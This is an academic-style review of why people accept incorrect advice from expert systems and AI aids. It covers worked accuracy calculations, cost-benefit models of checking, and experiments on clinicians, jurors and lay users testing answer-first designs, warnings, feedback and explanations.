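Some tasks have only two possible answers, such as deciding whether a buyer may cancel. If the aid is right 85% of the time on such a task, the user is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 59.5% of cases and both are wrong in 4.5%. They disagree in the other 36%, made up of 25.5% where the aid is right and 10.5% where the user is right.

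When they agree, the user has no decision to make, so her final accuracy depends on how she settles the disagreements.

| How the user settles disagreements | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 85% |
| Tosses a coin | 77.5% |
| Follows the aid in 90% of disagreements where it is right and 50% where it is wrong | 87.7% |
| Follows the aid in 70% of disagreements where it is right and 50% where it is wrong | 82.6% |
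| Always picks the right answer | 95.5% |

The users who reach 87.7% and 82.6% both reject the aid's advice in half of the disagreements where it is wrong, but only the first does better than always accepting, because she rejects right advice less often. The aid is right in 25.5 disagreements for every 10.5 in which the user is right, so a user gains from rejecting advice only if she rejects wrong advice more than about 2.4 times as often as right advice. The first user rejects wrong advice five times as often (50% against 10%), and the second less than twice as often (50% against 30%).

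Even the successful user gains only 2.7 correct answers per hundred cases. To do this, she has to work out her own answer in all hundred cases and then reconsider 36 of them. That effort may be well worth making when the cases concern cancer, but not when they concern something minor, such as curtains.

The assumption that errors are independent favors checking. Since an expert system's rules come from human experts, the program and a trained user may well miss the same exceptions. In the extreme case, the user is right only when the aid is also right. They then disagree in 15% of cases, and the aid is right in all of these, so any rejection is a mistake. Lehner and colleagues noticed this problem and questioned the popular idea that aids should imitate human experts. They put the loss of accuracy at only one percentage point in their example, but they assumed a more accurate user in one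 calculation than in the other. If the user is right 40% of the time after rejecting advice in both calculations, the loss is about five points.

### The price of effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, added the cost of effort to this kind of calculation. In their model, a user either accepts the advice or solves the problem herself. A rational user accepts the advice if

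A ≥ H − e / (g + l)

where A is the probability that the aid is right, H is the probability that the user would be right on her own, e is the cost of her effort, g is what she gains from a right answer, and l is what she loses from a wrong one.

For example, suppose a right answer earns her £10, a wrong one costs her £10, and she would pay £2 to avoid the effort of solving the problem. The last term is then 2/20, or 10 percentage points. If the aid is right 85% of the time, she should accept its advice unless she would be right more than 95% of the time alone. If a wrong answer costs her £190 instead, the term shrinks to one percentage point, and she should do the work herself if her own accuracy exceeds 86%. She can therefore be rational to follow an aid that is less accurate than she is, but this is harder to justify as the stakes rise.

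The model leaves out the option of reading the advice and checking one doubtful point, which may take much less effort than solving the whole problem. It also assumes the user knows how likely the aid is to be right.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether changing the payoffs changes behaviour. They had 180 people identify objects in distorted images with help from an AI system. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. Another earned 3p for each correct answer, plus 3p if they had solved it independently. A third earned 3p for each correct answer, with a 6p bonus for independent work only on images where the system had low confidence. The maximum payment was the same for everyone. The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved performance, whereas the bonus available on every image led people to put the reward ahead of accuracy.

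### Whether people weigh costs and benefits

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that overreliance is a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of a correct answer, perhaps unconsciously, and accept the advice when engaging doesn't seem worth it.

They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI system named one exit and was wrong 20% of the time, which made it about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants also saw the system's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the system was wrong, this path ran through a wall, so participants could catch the error by following the path.

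Without a highlighted path, people accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in small or medium-sized mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, where it saved the most work. When the system described its path in words ("left, up, right"), participants accepted wrong answers about as often as when it gave no explanation. An expert system's rule trace probably resembles the written directions more than the highlighted line, because the user has to compare each step with a statute located elsewhere.

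In a version where the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people will reject the advice if the error is obvious enough. When 114 participants each solved some mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents, they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger.

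A fixed level of trust in computers can't explain that last result, since the same people used the same system for both bonuses. The ELM can explain the effect of money as a change in motivation and the effect of clearer explanations as a change in ability. The maze experiments therefore count against trust as the whole explanation but are consistent with the two routes to persuasion.

These experiments also don't show that people check the right amount. A person who checks more for 50 cents than for one cent is responding to incentives, but she may still check far too little. In the experiments without a bonus, participants received a flat $4 and lost nothing by accepting a wrong exit, so their overreliance was hardly irrational.

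Experiments with language models give this account partial support. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, that separated several features of a model's answers. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower when answers cited sources or when wrong explanations contained inconsistencies. The cost-benefit account predicts this second result, because sources and inconsistencies both make an error easier to find. The result for explanations fits the account less well. The written directions in the maze experiments did not increase overreliance, so a fluent explanation from a language model may add something that a list of turns lacks, perhaps an appearance of authority, which Dijkstra's explanation accounts for better.

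In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could ask for AI advice, and some could earn money for accuracy. Those who could earn money asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, which again looks as if people were weighing effort against reward. However, access to advice nearly eliminated the tendency to withhold judgement, and paying for accuracy did not restore it to its level without AI. Incentives apparently made people more careful about using the advice, but not much more willing to admit that they didn't know.

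### How often wrong advice overturns right answers

Whether accepting advice is reasonable also depends on how much harm the advice does in practice. Medicine has the best figures, because researchers have recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a system.

In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) asked 216 faculty physicians, residents and final-year medical students to list possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases, first alone and then with one of two diagnostic programs. The correct diagnosis appeared on 39.5% of the lists beforehand and 45.4% afterwards. The clinicians added the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and dropped it in 6%.

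The 6% is a share of all cases, including the majority in which the clinician's initial list did not contain the correct diagnosis. Of the 764 lists that did contain it at the start, 117 (about 15%) lost it. The programs did more good than harm, but enough harm to make better judgement valuable. If the clinicians had kept every correct diagnosis and still made all their gains, about 51% of their lists would have contained the correct diagnosis.

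Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reviewed this and similar studies and found that clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of cases. A study by Berner found 8% and one by Westbrook found 7%, but in Westbrook's study the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, so the clinicians had good reason to use the system. The 11% comes from a study by McKibbon in which physicians chose their own electronic reference sources, so it is weaker evidence about systems that recommend an answer. None of the four studies had a control group for these changes, so some clinicians may have changed their minds because they thought about the case again.

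Goddard also pooled four experiments that did have control groups. Clinicians given incorrect computer advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for clinicians without it. She estimated that the advice raised the risk of error by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 44%.

The electrocardiogram experiment by Tsai and colleagues was one of the four. Its 30 physicians agreed with the computer's incorrect reading in 93 of 180 cases when they saw it, and gave the same incorrect reading in 78 of 180 cases when they did not. The effect is smaller than the large fall in accuracy that *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* reports, and the two accounts may count the answers differently. By Goddard's figures, the physicians would have made most of these errors without seeing the computer's reading.

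Counting agreement can also miss some of the harm. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave hospital residents an electrocardiogram with or without an incorrect computer reading. The reading had no effect on how the residents interpreted the electrocardiogram, but 30% of those who saw the reading recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. The experiment used only one electrocardiogram, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other cases, but it shows that a computer can influence what a person does without changing her interpretation.

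### Where the argument runs out

These figures support one part of the case for accepting advice. Someone who always accepts the advice of the aid in the worked example will be right 85% of the time in ordinary use and 0% in an experiment where all the advice is wrong. Researchers can't tell from the 0% figure whether always accepting the advice is a bad policy on average. To show that people would do better by checking, they also need to know how much correct advice people would reject if they checked.

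But users seldom know an aid's error rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

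The ten correct suggestions are a weak defence of the radiologists, because a system that is wrong 15% of the time will get ten in a row right about once in five attempts. The researchers had also arranged the sequence to make the system look credible, so the size of the drop may not be the same in a real clinic. Still, a user who relaxes after a short run of good advice is guessing at the system's accuracy, and the calculations above do not protect her if the guess is wrong.

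An average error rate can mislead her even if she knows it, because errors tend to cluster in unusual cases. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may make a confident error on unfamiliar kinds of input, and that people are least likely to catch errors in systems that have generally been reliable. The refund program has the same weakness. Out of 100 orders, it could be right about all 85 for standard goods and wrong about all 15 for made-to-measure goods, such as curtains. Its overall accuracy of 85% would then mislead her about its advice on curtains.

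When errors cluster, checking also takes less effort for anyone who knows the pattern. A user who checks only whether the goods were made to measure could catch all 15 errors without studying any rules. Lehner and colleagues similarly recommended that users understand how an aid works, and cited an earlier study in which even a rudimentary understanding led to much better performance. They also suggested that the aid could flag cases where users should probably ignore it. Such flags would help with known weaknesses, but a designer who forgot the exception for made-to-measure goods would presumably not write a warning about it either.

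Checking can be useful even when a system is usually right. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom software had diagnosed with one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them (9%). The doctors corrected 53 of these errors (about 60%) and missed 36, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they should not have had. Whether the checking was worthwhile overall depends partly on how many correct readings the doctors overruled.

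The harder objection is that a professional who skips a check may benefit at her client's expense. In the model by Holstein and colleagues, a rational user weighs her effort against her own gains and losses. Suppose a solicitor advises the curtain seller, who stands to lose £800 by giving an unnecessary refund, and checking the program's advice would take £20 of her time. If the advice is wrong in 15% of such cases and her check would catch half of the errors without overturning any correct advice, checking would save the client £60 on average. If nobody traces the mistake back to her, she still saves £20 by not checking. That may be rational in the model's sense, but the client is paying her to protect his £800 and would want her to check.

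## The view that agreement and prior knowledge explain the pattern

Dijkstra's results don't establish that people accepted the incorrect advice because they had studied it too little, as both explanations so far assume. He grouped participants by their own answers, so those who rejected advice may have differed from the rest before they saw any cases.

The pattern could arise without users placing any special trust in computers. Users who rejected the incorrect advice may have known more law, which would have helped them both to catch errors and to answer recall questions. Disagreeing may also have caused some of the effort, because a user who rejects a conclusion has to work out what is wrong with it, which gives her more to remember. Agreement may also make a case seem easy afterwards, because nothing interrupted the user.

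### How knowledge alone could produce the gap in recall

Suppose 100 people use the refund program on several cases, and 40 of them already know consumer law. These 40 each answer seven recall questions correctly, and the other 60 each answer five. People who know the law disagree with the advice at least once with probability 0.9. The others do so with probability 0.23, perhaps because they guess or because a conclusion seems unfair to them. Effort has no effect in this example.

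| | Disagree at least once | Always agree | Recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the field | 36 | 4 | 7 |
| Do not know the field | 13.8 | 46.2 | 5 |
| Total | 49.8 | 50.2 | |
| Average recall score | 6.4 | 5.2 | |

The two groups are almost the same size, and those who disagreed recall about 1.3 more items than those who always agreed. This gap arises entirely because 72% of those who disagreed know the field, compared with 8% of those who always agreed. There is no gap among people with the same knowledge, but a researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that those who always agreed had hardly read the advice.

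The example shows that a difference in recall like Dijkstra's could arise without any difference in study, but not that his did. Its even split resembles his groups of 36 and 35 only because of the probabilities used in the example, and nobody knows whether his participants differed this much in what they knew.

This explanation accounts less well for reported effort. People who know a field usually find its cases easier. If those who know the law rated their effort at 4 out of 10 and the others rated it at 5, the people who disagreed would average about 4.3 and those who always agreed about 4.9. Dijkstra found instead that those who disagreed reported more effort.

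Knowledge can therefore explain Dijkstra's whole pattern only if it made people work harder. It may have, since a user who has heard of the exception for made-to-measure goods has a reason to find out whether it covers curtains cut to fit a window, while a user who has never heard of it sees nothing to look up. But in that case the people who agreed did study less, and part of his account still holds.

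The groups could also have differed in traits other than knowledge. A conscientious person would probably work harder, remember more and catch more errors, however much law she knew at the start. If the groups differed mainly in conscientiousness, Dijkstra would be right that the 36 hardly studied the advice, but his explanation for it would be wrong.

### When the disagreement comes first

Imagine two users who have each spent five minutes on the curtain case and know equally little about the law. One accepts the refund. The other happens to remember a friend who couldn't return a made-to-measure blind. She rereads the program's second rule, looks for the relevant section of the statute, and has to decide whether her friend's experience was typical. After a quarter of an hour she rejects the advice.

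She will report more effort than the first user and will probably remember the case better. However, the two had studied it equally when she began to doubt the advice. Her extra work followed from the doubt, and the doubt came from a chance memory. (The work may still have mattered, since without it she might have dropped her objection.)

A researcher could test this account by scoring recall separately for each case instead of once for the whole session. If disagreement creates the extra work, a user who rejects the advice in one case out of five should remember that case unusually well, and the other four no better than people who accepted everything. If she is instead a more careful reader, she should remember all five better. On this account, reported effort should also increase with each rejection, but Dijkstra's comparison puts people who rejected one piece of advice in the same group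 as people who rejected all of it.

Ratings of ease raise a related problem if people give them after they have decided. A case may feel easy because it was easy, or because the program agreed with the user's first thought and she didn't have to think again. In the 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, the label and format of the advice affected such ratings, so they depend on more than the problem itself. Agreement seems quite likely to affect them too, and could lower reported effort. It can't explain the recall scores as easily, because feeling that a case was simple doesn't make anyone forget its facts.

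### Physicians who had the right answer first

If knowledge explains who rejects incorrect advice, experts should reject it more often than novices. Will's 1991 study compared expert and novice engineers using a faulty expert system. A more recent study of physicians also recorded what they were thinking as they decided.

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* reports experiments in which 47 novice physicians, more than half of them still medical students, decided whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease. Each participant diagnosed one patient alone and two with a system that displayed a scan, a table of lung measurements and a recommendation. One of the two recommendations was incorrect. The scan and measurements always supported the correct diagnosis, so participants had the information they needed to catch the error. The researchers told them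 that the system was 90% accurate and asked them to think aloud.

Without advice, 77% of the novices made the right diagnosis. Of the 47 given incorrect advice, 44 noticed it, and 24 of those 44 made the right diagnosis. But 36 of the 44 had begun with the right diagnosis, so at least 12 of the 20 final errors came from people who gave up a correct answer. These novices did not lack the knowledge to diagnose the patient, since they had already done so correctly.

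Jussupow and colleagues found no significant difference between the novices who ended up right and those who ended up wrong in self-rated expertise, progress through medical school or clinical experience. All of them were beginners, so this is a weak test of expertise in general. But 12 radiologists with an average of about nine years' experience also did not do significantly better than the novices when the advice was wrong. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real advantage, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts will reject wrong advice.

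The radiologists did rely less than the novices on the system to form a first opinion, and they checked more when incorrect advice contradicted them. Some then used the checking to find a diagnosis that would fit both their own view and the advice. They also ignored correct advice more often than the novices did. Experience may thus reduce reliance without making people much better at choosing when to rely. The theory of technology dominance, which Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) develop further in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, similarly separates the question of when professionals rely on a system from the question of how successful that reliance is.

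The recordings support the idea that disagreement creates work. A physician usually settled on her own diagnosis without much further thought if the recommendation matched it, but if the two differed, she noticed a problem and had to resolve it. Jussupow and colleagues explain how physicians responded to disagreement in terms of metacognition, the way people monitor and control their own thinking. A physician could monitor her own reasoning ("did I read the scan properly?"), the system's ("why would it suggest that?"), or both.

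Some monitored very little of either. One novice examined four pieces of information, correctly concluded that the patient had the disease, and then saw that the system disagreed. She considered the tool's accuracy and her own, then changed her answer without returning to the scan. She later explained that the system had a huge database behind it. This is close to what Dijkstra had in mind, because she deferred to the computer without examining its advice. But she had examined the patient's data first, so her agreement with the system is poor evidence that she skipped the case.

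Others went back to the data but checked only one side, so their extra effort did not test the advice fairly. Some reread the evidence for their own diagnosis and gave the system's little thought. One looked for a way to make the recommendation fit and settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that was wrong. The physicians who handled both correct and incorrect advice well reconsidered their own reasoning as well as the system's. One of them deliberately ignored the recommendation while forming her first opinion, then went through the scan again before rejecting the advice.

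Physicians were less confident when the advice contradicted them, whether or not it was correct. The average confidence rating was 1.81 among those who gave in to the system without checking, and 3.47 among those whose own reading of the data it had confirmed. People who agree with a system can therefore be comfortable or very uneasy about it. Dijkstra's 36 found the cases easier than the others did, so most of them probably missed the conflict rather than noticing it and giving in. They could have missed it through ignorance or haste.

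The study did not test what physicians remembered, so it can't show that resolving a conflict improves recall. Thinking aloud may also have made them reflect more than they would in a clinic. But the study does provide good evidence that a conflict with the advice can prompt physicians to start checking.

### What the ELM can absorb

A defender of Dijkstra can reasonably answer the argument from knowledge by pointing out that the ELM already counts prior knowledge among the conditions for taking the central route. If the participants who knew more law examined the advice more closely, found its faults and remembered it, they did what the model predicts. Explaining the pattern by knowledge would then partly restate the ELM.

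Prior knowledge can also help people reject wrong advice without studying it. In the worked example, people who know the law recognise the wrong conclusion at once and can answer some of the recall questions from what they already know. They can answer "How long does a buyer have to cancel?" this way, but not a question about the day on which the woman wrote to the seller. Under the ELM, knowledge works through closer reading, so people who answered the first question correctly without reading would not be evidence for it.

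The reply also weakens Dijkstra's claim that the 36 "just" trusted the expert system. If they lacked the knowledge to judge the advice, they may have read all of it and seen nothing wrong, which makes trust less necessary to explain why they accepted it.

A bigger problem for Dijkstra is the possibility that disagreement itself makes users put in more effort. The elaboration likelihood model (ELM) usually treats opinions as the result of thinking, but it also allows that a reader may think harder because a message contradicts her views. Her effort and recall would then be partly results of her disagreement, and a researcher could no longer use them to explain it.

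### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher could teach a random half of the participants about the exception for made-to-measure goods and teach the rest about something irrelevant, such as parking fines. The two halves would then differ in their knowledge of the relevant law but be alike on average in conscientiousness, memory and everything else. All participants would receive the same incorrect advice and answer recall questions about details that neither lesson covered, such as the reasons the program gave.

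If knowledge changes people's agreement without making them study the program's reasons, those who learned about the exception should reject the advice more often but remember the reasons no better. If it works as the ELM proposes, they should also spend longer on the reasons and remember more of them. If a test shows that people learned about the exception, but the lesson changes neither agreement nor recall, this piece of knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference between Dijkstra's groups.

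Testing the effect of disagreement requires a different manipulation. Participants could write down their own answer to a case before seeing any advice, and the program could then confirm or contradict that answer at random. Because the assignment is random, any average difference in later effort or recall between the two groups would come from the contradiction. Jussupow and colleagues came close to this design with a second group of 21 novices, who made their own diagnosis before seeing a recommendation that was correct in one case and incorrect in the other. Physicians who worked in this order more often ignored advice that contradicted them. A memory test would have made the study directly relevant to Dijkstra's result.

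The researcher should also record when people think, because a single effort rating at the end can't distinguish thinking done before a decision from thinking prompted by a disagreement. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* shows how response times can help. Its participants judged X-rays for bone fractures with advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a person. They took longer over the algorithm's advice, and a statistical model of their decisions suggested that they wanted more evidence before deciding. They were still more cautious with the algorithm when the human advisers were described as expert radiologists. On this task, at least, the computer label seems to have made people deliberate more, which is the opposite of what Dijkstra's explanation requires.

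Even this combination would leave open whether closer study helps people reject incorrect advice. To find out, a researcher has to assign people to study the advice closely.

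## What happens when people are made to study the advice

Dijkstra concluded that people agree with incorrect advice because they have hardly studied it. If so, making them study it should help them reject it and remember more of it afterwards. Those who think users are reasonably saving effort would expect extra study to help mainly where errors are easy to find, and to take effort even there. If agreement depends on prior knowledge, extra study should do little for people who don't know the law.

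Several research groups have run experiments that changed what people had to do, or what they knew, before they could accept advice. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used simulated systems that gave short, fixed recommendations. In 2026, researchers began to publish similar experiments that used wrong answers from language models.

### Making people answer first

One way to make users think is to withhold the advice until they have had time to form their own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) borrowed this idea from medicine, where a "cognitive forcing function" is anything that interrupts a quick decision, such as a checklist or a required pause.

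In one study, 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then choose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI system listed the ingredients it recognised and recommended replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so all its recommendations were for replacing the wrong ingredient. This resembles the curtain case, because the explanation was coherent but left out the one thing the user needed. However, these participants could have noticed the omission because they had the photograph in front of them.

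Some participants saw the recommendation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. These three kinds of forcing did about equally well, so Buçinca and colleagues combined them.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
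| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that they lost when the advice was wrong, but they would still have done much better on those questions without any advice. Over all the questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy, which implies that these participants did worse than people who saw the advice immediately when the advice was right. They found the right ingredient in about 67% of those questions, compared with about 72% for the other group (both figures are calculated from the averages).

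Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the task was difficult. The average was 2.84 with forcing and 2.86 without it, so from these ratings alone, forcing would appear to have had no effect. But participants who found the task harder did better when the AI was wrong, which is close to Dijkstra's finding about effort. They also did worse when the AI was right, which his comparison could not have shown because it covered only incorrect advice. Perhaps some of the people who work hard and catch errors argue with all advice, good or bad.

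Answering before seeing the advice protected people less when they had to judge whether a defendant was guilty. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements all pointing the same way. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants gave their own verdict (high, medium or low probability of guilt) before they saw the rating. The others saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict on a separate screen.

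In the third case, 49 of the 74 people who judged first (66%) gave the correct verdict, the one the witnesses supported, compared with 28 of the 76 who had already seen the wrong rating (37%). But when the people who had judged first saw the rating and had to confirm or change their verdict, the number who were correct fell from 49 to 32, which was not significantly better than the other group at the same step. At least 17 people therefore gave up a correct verdict they had reached on their own.

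Few of them went over to the system's side. Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up agreeing with the wrong rating, and since there were only three options, another 67 must have chosen "medium". If Agudo and colleagues had counted only agreement, those 67 would have looked like people who had resisted the advice, although it had probably moved many of them away from the right verdict. (Some may have changed their minds merely because they had to answer twice. A third group that judged twice without any advice would have settled this.)

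In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases with clearer evidence, and the system was wrong in three of them. This time they gave their verdicts as a probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the wrong rating averaged 18, and people who saw it first averaged 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Even with obvious evidence, the wrong rating shifted verdicts by nine or ten points.

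Agudo and colleagues argue that the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the system's rating, because only about 30% of each group then gave the right verdict in all three cases. This evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment. Participants gave their own verdicts on the 100-point scale and their assisted ones on the three-point scale, so it is hard to say how much anyone's accuracy fell. Getting all three cases right is also a demanding standard, since a person with a 68% chance of being right in each case would meet it only about 31% of the time.

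### People who check and follow the advice anyway

It would count against Dijkstra's account if many people who follow wrong advice have looked at the evidence against it. *Check the box!* cites Manzey and colleagues (2012), who study how people supervise automated processes, to support the point that some users check the necessary information and still follow an incorrect recommendation.

Suppose the user of the refund program opens the statute, scrolls past the exception for made-to-measure goods and accepts the refund. Anyone checking a log of her clicks would count this as verification. If she never connected the exception with the curtains, she would remember little of it, and Dijkstra would be nearly right about her, because she looked at the statute without studying it. If she understood the exception but assumed that the program was right, she would probably remember it well, and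 he would be wrong. Researchers couldn't distinguish these cases from the log, but they could by asking her to recall the exception.

At least 17 people in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues are more like the user who understood the exception. They had read the statements and drawn the right conclusion, so a failure to study the case can't explain why they abandoned that conclusion. Some novice physicians gave up a correct diagnosis of lung disease in much the same way. Some people evidently still rely too much on advice after studying the case, although neither experiment shows how common this is among people who accept wrong advice in ordinary use.

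### Warnings, responsibility and feedback

Instead of forcing people to stop and think, an employer could tell them that the system makes mistakes. This is easy to do, and the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) gives a reason to expect it to work, because a less credible source should prompt people to look at the content.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues tested the idea on 93 people, most of them psychology students. Each participant chose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs, using a dashboard that scored them. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' pages. Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential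 to verify the scores. Another group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

The warning led to some extra checking. In the first task, people who had read it opened an average of 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. But they spent only about half as long on the applicants' overview pages (121 seconds against 234), so part of the effect may have been a shift in attention. In the second task, the clearest difference was in the time spent on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot (32 seconds against 15).

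The warned participants did not choose significantly better applicants. They averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five in both tasks, while the group with basic instructions averaged 4.10 and 4.46. Yet the warned group rated its decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. To some extent, the warned participants were correctly reporting that they had checked more, rather than showing false confidence, because two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted scores without checking.

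Among individuals, those who opened more detailed pages did choose better applicants. The correlation between pages opened and correct choices was 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. These correlations don't show that checking improves decisions, because conscientious people may both open more pages and choose more carefully. Dijkstra's comparison has the same weakness.

Randomly assigning people to a warning avoids that weakness, but the experiment was too small to settle the question. The warning raised the number of detailed pages in the first task by about two thirds of a standard deviation. If the correlation of 0.49 came entirely from checking, the warned group should have gained about a third of a standard deviation in correct choices, or roughly a quarter of an applicant. The group gained 0.29 of an applicant, which is close to that prediction, but with some 30 people in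 each group the gain can't be distinguished from chance. In the second task the warned group did slightly worse than the group with basic instructions. There was also little room to improve, because averages were already above four out of five. The result therefore shows only that a paragraph of warning produces a small amount of checking, not that checking is useless.

Telling people that they were responsible changed neither their checking nor their choices, although they reported feeling more responsible. In older flight simulations by Skitka and colleagues, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. As a possible explanation, Kupfer and colleagues cite other research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. A solicitor's firm that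 wants its staff to verify advice might therefore do better to ask them which section they checked than to remind them who will be blamed for mistakes.

Letting people experience an aid's errors seems to work better than describing the errors to them. Kupfer and colleagues report that in earlier research, people who encountered a faulty aid during training later verified more and relied on the aid less. In 2026, Jones and colleagues found a larger effect with language models. Students who learned the correct answer after every discussion followed a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, students followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

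Feedback apparently taught the students which adviser to follow, but it didn't necessarily make them study the arguments. A good record raised the influence of a bare answer about as much as that of a conversation, and a bare answer contains no argument to study. In the ELM's terms, the students had acquired a better cue, which can cut errors while leaving users as inattentive to the content as before. Feedback also requires someone to supply the correct answers, and users of legal advice may wait months to find out whether the advice was right, if they ever do.

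### Explanations as a remedy

Explanations do not always make users examine advice, though designers have often hoped they would. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, the group that found the right ingredient in only 8% of the questions with wrong advice had an explanation on the screen every time. The researchers suspect that people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent.

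In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer and colleagues varied how often the assistant in a decision game was wrong and whether it explained its advice. Participants played about 50 rounds of each of three games, splitting a restaurant bill equally with two simulated diners. This meant anyone could gain in the short term by ordering lobster while the others ate hotdogs, but the best choice depended on how the simulated diners reacted to earlier orders. The assistant recommended a dish, and it also showed some participants a chart of the points they could expect from each choice.

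The chart raised the share of advice that people followed from about 30% to about 40% among the quarter who said they were least familiar with such games. It made no clear difference to how much advice anyone else followed. Schaffer and colleagues also measured awareness of the game by hiding the screen and asking participants to estimate, from memory, how often they and the other diners had cooperated. Among the quarter who claimed the most familiarity, people with the chart gave worse estimates than people without it. Those who claimed more familiarity tended to score lower on a test of the rules, so this group was not the most expert.

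Another version of the assistant required participants to enter their own estimates of the other diners' behaviour before it recommended anything. Awareness was slightly higher in this version than in the automatic one. Unlike people with the automatic version, those who used it also followed the assistant less when Schaffer and colleagues had built errors into its calculations. Entering the estimates themselves seems to have helped them notice when the recommendations were unreliable. The refund program could similarly ask the user which exceptions she has ruled out, if its designer had thought to include the question.

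Contrary to Dijkstra's result, people who knew more about the state of this game followed the assistant more often, probably because its advice was good. Even the most error-prone version would have made the best choice in 60% of rounds, and the participants did so in 59%. A person who had followed the game closely could see that the recommendation usually made sense. When advice is mostly right, attentive people may be more likely to agree with it, and Dijkstra's link between agreement and poor recall may hold only for advice that an attentive person would reject.

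### What people remember of advice

Dijkstra's other claim was about memory. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) provides the best evidence on this, testing whether people learn from advice they receive while making a decision. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of some nutrient. Each question depended on a single fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up three times with different meals. The first question tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact.

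To measure learning, Gajos and Mamykina divided the improvement between the first and third questions by the improvement possible. A person who went from 60% correct to 70% would score 10/40, or 0.25. They compared each type of AI advice with two kinds of feedback. One was only "Correct" or "Not quite" after the answer, and the other added a sentence stating the fact.

| What the AI provided | Learning with the AI | Learning with bare feedback | Learning with feedback and the fact |
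|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and the fact (251 people) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after the person's own answer (268 people) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| The fact without a recommendation (221 people) | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

In the first two experiments, the AI's advice helped people choose correctly at the time, but they learned no more from it than from the bare feedback. In the third, people had to work out for themselves which meal the fact favoured, and they learned about as much as those who received the fact as feedback. A replication gave the same result. The sentence about avocados was the same throughout, so the difference in learning came from whether people also received the answer.

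This supports Dijkstra better than his own data do. Every participant received all three kinds of help within an experiment, and Gajos and Mamykina randomly assigned facts to each kind. Differences in prior knowledge, conscientiousness or memory therefore can't explain why the same people learned less when the AI gave them the answer. Disagreement can't explain it either, because the AI was always right and a person could have agreed with it every time. An expert system that displays a conclusion above a list of rules uses the design from which people learned nothing. On this evidence, the user would learn more from a program that displayed the rules about online sales and left her to draw the conclusion.

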